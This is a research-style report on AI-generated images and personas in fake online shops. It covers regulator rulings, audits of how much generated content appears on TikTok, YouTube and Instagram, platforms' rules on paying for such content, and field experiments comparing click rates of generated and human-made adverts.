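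Heather Harris, another of Walsh's cases, paid £120 for two linen blouses she had seen on Facebook, from a boutique supposedly named after its owners, Sylvia and Grace. When poor-quality tops arrived, the seller offered to refund 15% of her money if she kept them, then 50%. She refused both offers and paid £27 to post the tops to China, where they got stuck in customs. The parcel came back five months later. The seller never refunded her, but her bank did.

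Some shops partly disclose that their stories are made up. Tribune Chronicle's *Beware of online ads with elaborate back stories* (2026) describes an advert about Nola Rene, a 72-year-old Swedish knitter selling her last sweaters. The advert had the word "advertorial" at the top and a notice at the bottom that the people in the photos were models, though few shoppers are likely to look for either.

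### Cases that reached a regulator

In January 2026 a company trading as WiggyDog paid for a Meta advert for a robot puppy. The video showed a puppy climbing out of a toy box, wagging its tail and licking someone's hand. The narrator, supposedly a grandmother, said the toy had fooled a neighbour who was a vet. Twenty-two people complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in Britain.

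The ASA asked whether the toy could do what the video showed. WiggyDog offered no evidence, but said it had withdrawn the advert and was reviewing its procedures. In March, the ASA ruled that the advert was misleading and must not appear again in the same form. It did not need to decide how the video was made, and its ruling refers to "real and/or AI-generated puppies". Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that even a label disclosing the use of AI would not have changed the ruling.

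ITV News bought one of these toys from TikTok Shop, the marketplace inside the TikTok app. STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* reports that the toy could only move backwards and forwards and squeak. Laura Merriman had bought two from TikTok Shop for £12.99 after seeing a video advert, and got a refund. Buyers who had used other websites were still trying to get refunds. TikTok had already removed the listing, and Meta removed the advertiser.

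The ruling banned an advert that WiggyDog had already dropped, and it included no fine or order to repay anyone. Losing access to Meta probably cost the seller more than the ruling did.

Regulators can do even less when they can't find the seller. The ASA also ruled against Luxelle-London, whose closing-down adverts on Facebook in November 2024 were signed by "Margaret and Edith". Nobody answered the ASA's enquiries, and the ruling names the advertiser as "person(s) unknown".

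In July 2025, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, named four "ghost stores" in public warning notices. Its *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses* alleges that the shops were based overseas, were not closing down and sent low-quality clothes. To issue such a notice, the regulator needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but not proof. It also wrote to Meta and to Shopify, a Canadian company whose software many online shops run on, asking them to act against such sellers. They can cut off a shop's customers or its checkout even if nobody knows who owns it.

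### Who earns from a sale

None of these investigations includes a seller's accounts, but an invented example can show where the money goes. Suppose a false boutique sells the $40 coat mentioned earlier and spends $8 to buy and ship a poor imitation, a fifth of the price, as Walsh's purchases suggest. The seller pays the ad platform $1 a click, and one click in 20 leads to a sale, so advertising costs $20 per coat. The card processor keeps 3%, or $1.20, which leaves the seller $10.80.

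A buyer who disputes the payment may get it back through a chargeback, in which the buyer's bank reclaims the money from the seller's payment firm. The payment firm then tries to recover it from the seller.

| | No refund | Seller refunds half | Chargeback, seller still trading | Chargeback, seller gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | −$40.00 | −$20.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Seller | +$10.80 | −$9.20 | −$29.20 | +$10.80 |
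| Supplier and postage | +$8.00 | +$8.00 | +$8.00 | +$8.00 |
| Ad platform | +$20.00 | +$20.00 | +$20.00 | +$20.00 |
| Payment firm | +$1.20 | +$1.20 | +$1.20 | −$38.80 |

The ad platform receives $20 in every column. The payment firm can lose far more than its fee, so it has a stronger reason to watch for sellers who disappear. Many payment firms hold back part of a risky seller's takings.

The table also shows why a seller would bargain over refunds. If every buyer who complains gets a full refund, the seller loses money once more than 27% of buyers complain. If they all settle for half, that threshold rises to 54%. It rises further if some give up without a refund.

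A false boutique that sends a bad coat can still outbid an honest seller in the ad auction. As before, the honest seller can afford to bid up to 50 cents a click, and a shop that sends nothing can afford $2.00. The false boutique can afford $1.60. Sending the coat lowers its maximum bid by only 40 cents, and gives it a real tracking number and a chance to argue that the customer is merely dissatisfied.

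Other companies also earn money from these shops. Shopify charges shops a subscription and usually fees on their sales, and 11 of Walsh's 20 sites used it. TikTok can earn from both the advert and the sale when a purchase goes through TikTok Shop. But a marketplace that handles the payment can also return it, which may be why Merriman got a refund when other buyers did not.

Some sellers advertise on social networks without paying them. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven accounts whose videos of apparently AI-generated craftspeople had hundreds of thousands of views. The platform can still earn from the adverts around such videos. After Which? reported the accounts, TikTok removed those it hosted. YouTube labelled a number of the videos as AI-generated, but the label doesn't tell viewers that the products aren't handmade. Ramsey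 (2026), in *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites*, investigated an advert in a solitaire app that led to a fake Marks & Spencer shop. The app's owner and the firms that sell its advertising space would normally share the revenue from such an advert.

These scams can also harm genuine shops that have no part in the sale. Deanna Newman runs an online jewellery shop in Ontario called C'est La Vie, and buyers mistook it for a scam site. This Is Tucson reports that one buyer offered her sympathy for the death of her son, apparently part of the scammers' story. The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* describes a fake C'est La Vie, supposedly in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter, whose supposed owner was closing it after her husband's death. A real jeweller in the city told the BBC that such lies damage the credibility of family businesses.

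### What AI added

Much of this deception needs no AI. Sellers have long copied other people's product photographs, faked reviews and invented closing-down sales. They have also used drop-shipping, in which a shop holds no stock and passes each order to a supplier who posts the goods, though Walsh notes that plenty of legitimate shops also use drop-shipping. A generated picture of a jumper may be only slightly more useful to a dishonest seller than a stolen photograph, although it is harder to trace with a reverse image search.

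AI makes a bigger difference to video than to photographs. A seller once needed a toy that could do it, a trained animal or a skilled animator to show a toy puppy climbing out of its box, but can now generate the scene. This has largely removed what reason shoppers had to trust a filmed demonstration more than a photograph.

Sellers can also replace the presenters cheaply. *Wuffy and Other ‘AI’ Dogs*, from the US watchdog Truth in Advertising, describes a YouTube advert for the same kind of puppy, with almost the same script but narrated by a grandfather. Katersky and colleagues found four nearly identical lamp videos in which different middle-aged men recited one script in what looked like the same garage. Christina Inge, a digital media expert, told AFP that sellers test hundreds of versions "to find the audience for the fake". Ad platforms' own tools can do much of this testing. When the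 BBC contacted the Birmingham C'est La Vie, the name on its website temporarily changed to "Alice and Fred".

### How investigators identify AI

The lamp videos are fairly strong evidence of AI, because four real craftsmen are unlikely to share a garage and a script. The watermark that Dasic found is also fairly strong evidence. The Australian regulator says that a picture's web address sometimes shows that the picture is AI-generated. In other cases, the evidence is often only that a picture looks wrong. Which? judged some of the craftspeople it looked at "too perfect, almost cartoonish", and a professor who examined pictures of Eileen and Patrick, the supposed owners of the Birmingham shop, for the BBC said much the same. Retouched photographs of real models can also look like that.

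Detection software cannot always establish whether a video is fake. For Which?'s *Ultra realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams*, a team at Kingston University ran several detection tools on eight videos that Which? considered fake, and the results were conclusive for only three. A separate expert, who had time to analyse three of the eight, judged all three fake, although the Kingston team had identified them as real.

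Showing that a shop misled its customers is easier, since anyone can compare what arrived with the picture. But investigators usually choose shops that already look suspicious or have drawn complaints. Walsh picked sites partly by their bad reviews, so disappointing orders were to be expected. Every order did disappoint, but that result can't be used to estimate what share of small online shops are fake.

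## Counts of generated content in feeds and shops, and the rules on earning from it

Measuring how common generated content is requires a sample that wasn't chosen for looking suspicious. Several groups have tried to count generated content on large platforms, and their results range from about 2% to 25%, depending on where they looked and what they counted.

### TikTok and Instagram search results

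The best-documented count comes from *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), published by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms. In June 2025, the researchers searched for 13 hashtags using new accounts set up to appear to be in Spain, Germany and Poland. The hashtags covered Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, health and history, in English and in translation. Two people independently judged the top 30 results for each search without seeing captions or AI labels, then discussed any disagreements.

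Between 21% and 27% of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, depending on the country and the date. More than 80% of these looked like photographs or film. Stanusch and colleagues put Instagram's share at about 4.9%, but their figures for the three countries add up to 19 of 690 results, or 2.8%.

The audit's results depend heavily on the choice of hashtags. Averaged over the three countries and two dates, TikTok's history searches returned 29% AI content and its health searches 10%. The researchers chose some topics partly because AI pictures about them had already gone viral, which probably raised the total. None of the hashtags concerned shopping, so the audit doesn't measure how common generated product pictures are. It is also 18 months old, and newer counts may differ because video generators have improved a lot since.

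Of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts all used AI imagery. Stanusch and colleagues call these accounts "agentic AI accounts", although a person could still be making each post by hand.

About half of the AI content on TikTok had no label or other disclosure, and creators had added all but one of the official labels themselves. On Instagram, 3 of 13 AI posts had a label, and its website didn't display labels at all. TikTok users shared AI videos about 15% more often than other videos. Engagement did not differ significantly between labelled and unlabelled AI videos, but this is weak evidence that labels don't reduce engagement, because creators chose which videos to label.

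### Recommendations to a new YouTube account

In late 2025, Kapwing, a company that makes AI video tools, opened a new YouTube account and examined the first 500 Shorts (short vertical videos) that YouTube recommended. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI slop, according to RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users*. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* quotes Kapwing's definition, which covers "carelessly produced, low-quality content" made with automated tools to collect views or subscribers, or to influence political opinions. The count therefore excludes carefully made AI videos and depends on someone's judgment of what is careless.

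Kapwing also checked 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels and found 278, just under 2%, that posted nothing but slop. The two results are compatible because the 278 exclude channels that mix slop with ordinary videos, and because a few busy channels can supply a large share of what a new user sees.

YouTube has almost no data on a new account, so the test shows roughly what it recommends before personalisation. The 500 videos are still a small sample, because they came from one account on one occasion and each recommendation can depend on what the account watched before. The share of AI videos could be far higher than 21% for someone who regularly watches them and far lower for someone who skips them.

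### Feeds made only of generated video

OpenAI's Sora app had a feed in which every video was AI-generated. Users typed a description, got a video and could publish it for others to scroll through. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) recorded everything on the public feed for 54 days between February and April 2026 and counted 3.3 million videos, about 61,000 a day. OpenAI closed the app and website shortly afterwards.

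People kept generating video after the closure. Coignion and colleagues added their own measurements to figures from six other companies, and estimate that specialised services produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos a year. Grok Imagine, from the company behind the Grok chatbot, accounts for 3.8 billion of these. Sora's public feed would have supplied only 22 million a year at its measured pace. These are counts of videos produced, many of which may never appear in a feed.

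Cost may be one reason an all-generated feed is hard to sustain. In the paper's median estimate for 2026, 7.16 billion videos need 72,600 AI chips, or about five minutes of chip time per video, including training and idle time. If an hour on a chip costs $2, a video costs about 18 cents. At $2 in advertising per thousand views, the average video would need almost 90 views to cover that. YouTube and TikTok avoid this cost when creators make their videos with another company's tool.

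### Suspected fake shops

The most recent figure for shops is much higher. The Atlanta Focal's *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026) reports on Scamwise's analysis of more than 250,000 shopping sites that users submitted to its website-checking tool between March and October 2026. Scamwise's software rated over 100,000 of them as definite or likely scams, and 74% of those used AI-generated content.

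The 74% therefore applies to suspected scams, not online shops in general, and users often submitted sites that already looked wrong. The article's figure of one new scam shop reported roughly every three minutes is not further evidence of scale, because it is about the same rate as 100,000 shops in eight months.

Scamwise has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Online Scam Storefronts Are the #1 Thing People Check* (2026) says AI has "industrialized" fake shops, then advises readers to paste a shop's address into Scamwise's checker before paying. That doesn't make the 74% figure wrong, but The Atlanta Focal doesn't explain how the software recognised AI content, how often it was mistaken, or how much AI content a site needed to be counted. A shop with one generated paragraph in its returns policy might count the same as one with invented owners.

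It would also help to know how many honest shops use AI content. If half of honest small shops used some AI text or pictures, finding them on a site would multiply the odds that it is a scam by only about 1.5. If one in ten did, the same finding would multiply the odds by more than seven.

Some of Scamwise's other results partly reflect how its software flags shops. The firm describes the age of a web address as one of its strongest signals, so the software tends to flag new shops, and 40% of those it flagged were less than 90 days old. If AI content also raises a site's score, the 74% figure has the same problem. The finding that seven in ten flagged shops were offline 90 days after the check is more useful, because the software couldn't have used that information and real shops rarely disappear so quickly.

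Scamwise also looked for ad-click identifiers, which are codes that platforms add to a web address when someone follows a link. A fifth of the confirmed fake shops in its data had one. Of those, 42% had a Google code, 29% a Facebook code and 10% an Instagram code, or about 8%, 6% and 2% of all the confirmed fakes. Google objected that its code can persist after it suspends an advertiser, and that scammers can copy it from site to site. Facebook's code also appears on links in ordinary posts. But users who submit only a shop's name and domain leave the code out, so adverts may have led users to more of these shops than the codes suggest.

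A year earlier, the security firm Netcraft's *Inside the 2025 Fake Shop Shift* reported only "early signs" of AI-generated text, images and whole websites among fake shops, many of which reused photographs from the real brand's website. Yet McCarty Carino (2026), in *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*, reports that Netcraft also found 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands in 2025, a total that isn't limited to shops. AI use among fake shops may have risen from "early signs" to Scamwise's 74% within a year, but Scamwise may also count small amounts of AI text that Netcraft's analysts would not have noticed.

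Other security figures cover fake shops but don't measure AI use. *Fake shop scams more than double in first half of 2026* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gen, the company behind Norton and Avast, blocked 114.2 million fake-shop attacks in the first half of 2026, more than double the earlier number. One busy shop can account for thousands of blocked attacks.

### Why the counts are uncertain

Detection software both misses AI content and flags genuine content, and these errors distort small shares much more than large ones. The measured share is

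true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If AI content makes up 25% of a feed, the detector flags 26% of posts, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true share is 3%, it flags 7.6%, and nearly two-thirds of those are not AI-generated. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this, but the rates change with each new generation of AI models.

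Stanusch and colleagues judged that no tool was reliable enough for the blurry, edited clips common on social media, so they used two human coders. The coders disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and about 4% of later posts. A 4% disagreement rate matters little when the result is 25%, but it is larger than Instagram's whole share. The coders discussed their disagreements and marked the posts still in doubt as unclear, which were 3.65% of those on TikTok and 0.7% of those on Instagram. They could also agree and be wrong, since a convincing video can fool both coders.

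Some AI tools mark their output with a watermark or a hidden record of its origin. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* that dishonest users can get around these marks, and that the marks don't help with content from unregulated open-source models.

Even an honest creator may now post AI videos that contain no such mark. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes explainer videos that spread quickly after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model writes a program that draws every frame, so the creator never uses a video generator. A week after the release, the newsletter Latent Space wrote that these videos had "taken over the timeline". The platforms have published no figures for them, and a coder classifying videos by the usual faults of AI imagery could easily mistake them for ordinary animation.

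Stanusch and colleagues studied search results because they depend less on the user than feeds do, which makes them easier to study. Their 25% therefore isn't the share of AI videos that a typical TikTok user sees. To measure that, researchers would need many volunteers to share what appears on their screens.

None of these counts measures the share of adverts that AI made. That share is hard to estimate from an ad library, because the library generally doesn't show how an advertiser made a picture, and adverts can disappear from it when a campaign ends. Meta has also cleaned up the results of searches that people are likely to run in its ad library, which is another reason not to treat them as a fair sample.

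### How posts earn money without selling anything

The makers of these posts can earn from attention much as platforms do. *After One-Click Video* traces the method to content farms, websites that chose topics by how much advertisers would pay and published cheap articles on them, written from templates. A publicly traded company was already in this business more than ten years ago.

Some pages still earn money by sending people from social media to a website full of adverts. Suppose a page posts 100 generated pictures that cost 5 cents each, and 99 of them get almost no views. The other reaches 200,000 people, and 1% of them follow its link. If each of these 2,000 visitors sees ten adverts, at $2 per thousand showings, the page earns $40 from pictures that cost $5. A human illustrator charging $20 a picture would have cost the page $2,000. Stanusch and colleagues compare posting in bulk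 like this to trying every combination on a lock.

The social network has some reason to discourage these links, since they take people away from its adverts. Its incentive is different when it pays creators directly, because the audience then stays in the feed.

Some platforms pay creators a share of advertising revenue, while others pay bonuses based on views or engagement. Under terms introduced in 2023, YouTube pools the revenue from adverts between Shorts, allocates money to creators according to their views, and lets them keep 45% of their allocation. If the adverts bring in $1,000 and there are no music licences to pay for, creators get $450 and YouTube keeps $550. If 21% of the views go to AI slop, its makers receive $94.50 of the creators' money. If those views would otherwise have gone to other paid creators, those creators lose the $94.50, while YouTube's share stays the same.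 YouTube earns more if the slop makes people watch for longer, and less if it drives them away.

Kapwing estimated that the 278 slop channels it identified earn about $117 million a year, or roughly $420,000 each. The Decoder reports that one Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, which shows an animated monkey in absurd situations, has 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year. These estimates probably don't come from the channels' accounts. Both equal about $2 a year for every thousand views the channels have ever had, and creators commonly report much lower rates for Shorts. The true earnings could therefore be far smaller, although a video that costs a few cents to make can still be profitable at low rates.

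### Which platforms pay for generated content

Gao and colleagues collected the published rules of 40 popular social platforms between April and June 2025. Of these, 27 had explicit rules on AI content, but only six limited what people could earn from it: DeviantArt, Medium, Patreon, Pixiv, Reddit and SoundCloud. Most of the six serve writers, artists or musicians.

Medium, Pixiv and Reddit barred creators from earning money from AI-generated content. On Medium, a writer who put AI-generated text behind the paywall could permanently lose access to the payment programme, with no appeal. DeviantArt allowed sales of AI art if the seller labelled it, and could refund buyers of unlabelled work. SoundCloud approved AI music for payment only if the musician had made it with one of its partners' tools. Only Medium and SoundCloud described how they detected violations.

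In economic models, platforms don't voluntarily give less reach or money to generated content that holds attention as well as other content. Medium pays less for generated content and keeps fully AI-generated articles out of its wider recommendations, but it is funded by subscriptions rather than by selling attention. Reddit, which sells advertising, is a better counterexample.

Refusing to pay creators is a weaker counterexample than showing their posts to fewer people. A platform that stops paying for a post but leaves it up can still sell the adverts around it, and may keep the creator's share. It loses money only if creators respond by posting less and users then spend less time in the feed, whereas showing a popular post to fewer people risks losing some attention immediately.

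YouTube's rules on earning from AI content mainly restrict repetitive channels. Creators must disclose realistic AI content, but Cao notes that YouTube says disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. In July 2025, after Gao and colleagues had finished collecting rules, YouTube updated its guidelines on "inauthentic" content to better identify mass-produced and repetitious videos. A carefully made AI film can still earn money, but a channel that posts the same monkey video with small changes is at greater risk of losing its eligibility.

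The effect of the earning rules depends on enforcement. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, used the term "AI slop" in an annual letter in January 2026 and promised to combat it by building on the company's systems against spam and clickbait. YouTube also encourages people to make videos with AI. According to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026), Mohan reported that over a million channels had used AI tools in December 2025. The two policies are consistent if YouTube can tell careful AI videos from careless ones, which is harder than detecting AI.

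Gao and colleagues found no AI-specific limits on earnings at Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, though all three required labels on some realistic AI content. They searched for AI-related words, so they could have missed general rules that also affect AI posts. In 2025, for example, Meta's and TikTok's payment programmes required original content. Such a rule can exclude a page that copies other people's videos, but it doesn't necessarily exclude a newly generated picture of a boy and his driftwood horse.

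## Experiments on whether generated adverts draw clicks and sales

In an ad auction, a generated picture helps the advertiser only if people click on it. Researchers have measured clicks in live campaigns on news sites, Google, Instagram and X, and have asked people to choose between adverts shown side by side. Their results range from no difference to about 50% more clicks. Much of this variation comes from what each team compared, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its baseline.

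*Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019) includes a test of twenty health adverts on Microsoft's advertising platform in spring 2020. Adverts that a program wrote from scratch got about 28% fewer clicks than adverts written by people. A second program rephrased existing adverts. Its versions of the human adverts got 32% more clicks than the originals, and its versions of the machine-written ones did about as well as the human ones.

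### Sibling adverts on news sites

The largest study uses Taboola's records of every English-language advert it ran between 3 June and 15 August 2023, a period that includes the launch of its free advert generator. Advertisers who choose an AI tool may differ from those who don't, and they may use it for products that sell easily. Exner and colleagues therefore compared "sibling" adverts, which one advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign. Siblings promoted the same product and linked to the same page, but each set included at least one advert with an image from Taboola's generator and at least one with an image the advertiser had uploaded.

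Advertisers tend to keep successful adverts running for longer. To stop this from distorting the comparison, the researchers ignored each group's data from after the first sibling advert stopped running. This left 4,633 adverts from 202 advertisers, in 1,186 groups of about four. Taboola did not tell viewers which images were AI-generated.

In the raw data behind the earlier Shop A example, AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, 17% higher than the 0.65% for human-made ones. The gap disappears when the researchers compare each advert only with its siblings. After adjusting for features such as the caption and image contrast, they estimate that AI images get about 4% fewer clicks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% fewer to 6% more, which includes no difference but excludes a 17% gain.

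An invented example shows how pooling campaigns can produce such a gap:

| | AI: showings | AI: clicks | AI: rate | Human: showings | Human: clicks | Human: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo campaign | 52,000 | 520 | 1.00% | 30,000 | 300 | 1.00% |
| Laptop campaign | 48,000 | 240 | 0.50% | 70,000 | 350 | 0.50% |
| Both together | 100,000 | 760 | 0.76% | 100,000 | 650 | 0.65% |

AI and human images have the same click rate within each campaign. But people click more on gazebo adverts than on laptop adverts whichever kind of image is used, and gazebos account for 52% of the AI showings and only 30% of the human ones, so AI images have a higher click rate overall. That could still happen if their click rate were slightly lower in both campaigns.

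Click-through rates differ at least this much between real campaigns. In four pairs of sibling adverts that Exner and colleagues present, the rates range from about 0.5% in one campaign to almost 2% in another, while siblings differ by no more than a third of a percentage point. Shop A would therefore need an unusually good picture to gain as much as it did in the example.

Even sibling adverts may have had somewhat different audiences, because Taboola's system decides who sees each one. Some advertisers may also have uploaded AI images made elsewhere, which the study would count as human-made. The images are old, since the adverts ran in 2023, although PPC Land (2026) dates the data to 2025 in its account of Taboola's announcement of the results.

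### Images that don't look like AI

Some images can do well and others badly even when the average is zero. To measure how artificial the images looked, Exner and colleagues asked online workers to rate all 1,751 images in the sibling groups on a five-point scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated", with five workers rating each image. The last column below, calculated from the paper's coefficients, compares an AI image with a human-made image that has the same rating.

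| Rating | Share of AI images | Share of human-made images | Estimated clicks on AI image compared with human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely human-made | 6% | 10% | +33% |
| Likely human-made | 41% | 53% | +17% |
| Not sure | 12% | 12% | +3% |
| Likely AI-generated | 33% | 22% | −10% |
| Definitely AI-generated | 8% | 3% | −21% |

The advantage in the first row and the decline down the column are both statistically significant. The study's main finding is that AI images beat human-made ones only when they don't look AI-generated.

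Some accounts of the study say over 45% of the AI images passed as human-made and others say about 59%, but both figures come from the same ratings. The first two rows of ratings add up to 47%, and the "not sure" row brings the total to 59%. The lower figure is a better measure of how many images the raters took for human work, because it leaves out the "not sure" ratings. Exner and colleagues released the latest version of the study in December 2025, with a fifth author, Ziqian Ding. MediaCat UK's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports that this version uses the 59% figure.

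Human-made images also get fewer clicks if they look artificial. The raw click-through rate was 0.67% for human-made images that didn't look AI-generated and 0.55% for those that did. For AI images, the corresponding rates were 0.79% and 0.62%.

The raters associated strong, warm colours with AI, and the AI images did have more of both. But they wrongly took large faces and attractive compositions as signs of human work. Taboola's generator produced more of these than the human advertisers did.

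People may have avoided the artificial-looking adverts for reasons other than suspecting AI. The researchers didn't randomly assign how artificial an image looked, and artificial-looking images may have other faults that the researchers' 18 or so measures of colour, sharpness and content don't capture. The raters were also asked to judge each image, whereas someone reading the news may never wonder how an advert was made.

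Exner and colleagues recreated 48 of the AI adverts with a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024. The average artificiality score fell, though some images still looked artificial. If AI images looked no more artificial than the average human-made image, the 2023 coefficients would imply that they draw about 9% more clicks. This extrapolation may not hold, because viewers may become more suspicious as they see more generated images.

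### Adverts made entirely by AI

Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose found a larger benefit. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, they compared adverts by human experts with AI-modified versions of the same adverts and with new ones created entirely by AI. After a laboratory experiment, they ran the adverts on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites, apps and videos.

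In a field test promoting cosmetics, fully generated adverts got up to 19% more clicks than experts' adverts. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, published by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools, gives the click rates as 4.44% and 3.73%. The test had 105,999 showings and 4,026 clicks across ten versions. If the showings were divided equally, the experts' advert got only about 400 clicks, and the true gain could plausibly be from 5% to 33%.

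Adverts that AI only modified, for example by changing the background or a face, did not do significantly better than the originals. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that people found the modified adverts less realistic. This matters for honest sellers, because a real photograph of a coat with a generated snowy street behind it is a modified advert. The extra clicks came from fully generated pictures, which have no photograph of the product to keep them accurate.

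Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) reports that generated adverts were most effective when AI also redesigned the product's packaging. Dataïads puts the gain at about 15% over generated adverts with the existing packaging. A company that ran such an advert without changing its real packaging would be showing shoppers a package it doesn't sell.

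### Adverts chosen by predicted response

The biggest gain comes from a system that learns what people click on. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura describe it in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*. It combines an image generator with two predictive models and is meant to find pictures that perform well and suit the brand.

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports on a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Pictures from an AI system had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, 51% higher than the 0.65% for a professional designer's pictures. A second AI system, which chose pictures only for their looks, reached 0.78%.

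The comparison between the two AI systems is more informative than the 51% figure, which depends on one designer's skill. Both systems generated their pictures, but the one that predicted clicks got 26% more clicks. Ad platforms' own tools also favour pictures that draw a response.

The advantage over human work was much smaller in a second test 18 months later. The system's pictures had a click-through rate of 3.38%, against 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign, a relative gain of 4%. The researchers had not retrained the system, and the company's campaign was new. Both rates were higher than before, and the test took place during an important booking season.

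### Written adverts and mixed teams

Language models can write persuasive adverts, at least when people have to compare them with human ones. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they preferred an AI advert or a human one, shown side by side. In a study of 800 people, participants chose the AI advert 59.1% of the time. It did best when the adverts appealed to authority (63.0%) or to other people's approval (62.5%), both of which a dishonest seller can easily invent.

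In a feed, people can ignore both adverts, so a 59% preference does not mean 59% of the clicks. The result also depends on the task. In an earlier study by the same team, which used adverts written for particular personality types, 400 people chose the AI version only 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* used three language models to write adverts for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms. The personalised adverts did not get significantly more engagement than the general ones.

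Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on adverts for a think tank's annual report. About 2,000 of the adverts then ran on X, where they were shown 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did equally well on average. The confidence interval for the human-AI teams runs from about 6% fewer clicks than the all-human teams to 4% more.

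People rated the human-AI teams' text higher but their images lower. The better text should have brought in about 1% more clicks, too small an increase to show up in the overall result. The human-human teams could also use an image generator, DALL-E 3, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing a human colleague with an AI agent and can't show whether generated pictures work better than photographs.

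The human-AI teams produced 50% more adverts per person, though their adverts were more alike. For an advertiser who can test adverts cheaply, a larger selection may be worth more than a slightly better average advert.

### Labels

In the Google test, adverts with a label such as "AI-generated" had an estimated click-through rate of 2.56%, compared with 3.73% for unlabelled human-made adverts and 4.44% for unlabelled, fully generated ones. The widely reported fall of 31.5% compares the labelled adverts with the human-made ones, so it combines the effect of using AI with the effect of disclosing it. The labelled rate is 42% lower than the rate for unlabelled, fully generated adverts, but this comparison is rough because the labelled adverts apparently included some that AI had only modified.

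Wu, Zhang and Mehra assume in their disclosure model that viewers value labelled AI content at, on average, 0.5 of its quality. If clicks are a fair measure of value, the Google test suggests a fraction of about 0.58. The assumption looks reasonable for cosmetics adverts, but the fraction could be very different for other products and other labels.

Some studies find that disclosure does less harm or even helps. *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that people liked an advert more, and were more willing to click on it, when they thought it explained AI's role clearly. The effect was stronger when the advert also signalled that it complied with regulations. But the study compared clear disclosures with vague ones, so it doesn't show whether adverts with a clear label do as well as adverts with no label.

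Le and colleagues also review earlier experiments, with mixed results:

- Baek and colleagues found that disclosure made adverts less credible and people less willing to donate, but the harm was smaller when the AI seemed more human.
- Grigsby and colleagues found that disclosure reduced trust, particularly in adverts about intangible qualities such as the people providing a service.
- Kirk and Givi found that using AI to write emotional messages reduced customers' loyalty, but using it for factual messages did not.
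- Jin and Tao found that people would pay more when the wording presented AI pictures as "created".

Most of these experiments measured attitudes or intentions rather than real clicks. They suggest that an AI label harms an advert most when the advert relies on a personal or emotional connection. The label may matter little on a kettle advert with an AI-generated background, but it would undermine the story behind a picture of an elderly knitter selling her last sweaters.

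People also penalise unlabelled adverts that they identify as AI-generated. Meguellati and colleagues report a penalty of 21.2 percentage points when participants correctly identified the AI advert, though 29.4% of participants chose the AI advert despite knowing its origin. Recognising AI may not cause the whole penalty, since people who already dislike an advert may be quicker to say that AI made it.

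### Which adverts earn the most

Generated adverts did best in these tests when they had no label and looked real. A seller who wants clicks therefore has a reason to generate the picture, make it look real and leave off the label.

At the click rates in the Google test, a seller with a labelled advert has to bid 73% more per click in the ad auction to get the same score as a seller with an unlabelled generated advert, and 46% more to match a seller with an unlabelled human-made one. A law requiring labels on all generated adverts would remove the disadvantage against other generated adverts if sellers obeyed it, but not the disadvantage against human-made ones.

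Platforms also have an incentive to avoid labels, because a labelled advert that draws fewer clicks is worth less in the auction. They may still want labels if these prevent a wider loss of trust, but prominent labels would reduce revenue immediately, while any benefit would come later.

An advert can earn clicks whether or not its product is real. Exner and colleagues had no data on the pages behind the adverts. In one of their published pairs, headlined "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!", the two versions had click-through rates of 1.30% and 1.41%. We can't tell from these rates whether anyone received a cheap gazebo.

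### What small advertisers gain

The strongest argument for generated adverts is that they help small, honest businesses. A picture from DALL-E 3 cost $0.04 in 2024, compared with $100 for one from a freelance designer, according to the Technical University of Munich (2024). Suppose a shop buys 10,000 showings for $130 and gets 65 clicks with either picture. Including the cost of the picture, it pays $3.54 a click with the designer's and $2.00 with the generated one. A company that buys ten million showings at the same rates saves less than a fifth of a cent per click.

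Exner and colleagues found that AI images helped advertisers with fewer past showings more than they helped large, experienced ones. The researchers compared adverts within each advertiser's own campaigns, so the difference isn't simply a result of small advertisers choosing easier products. Small advertisers may be getting better pictures, because matching the average human-made advert is an improvement for a shop that can't afford a designer.

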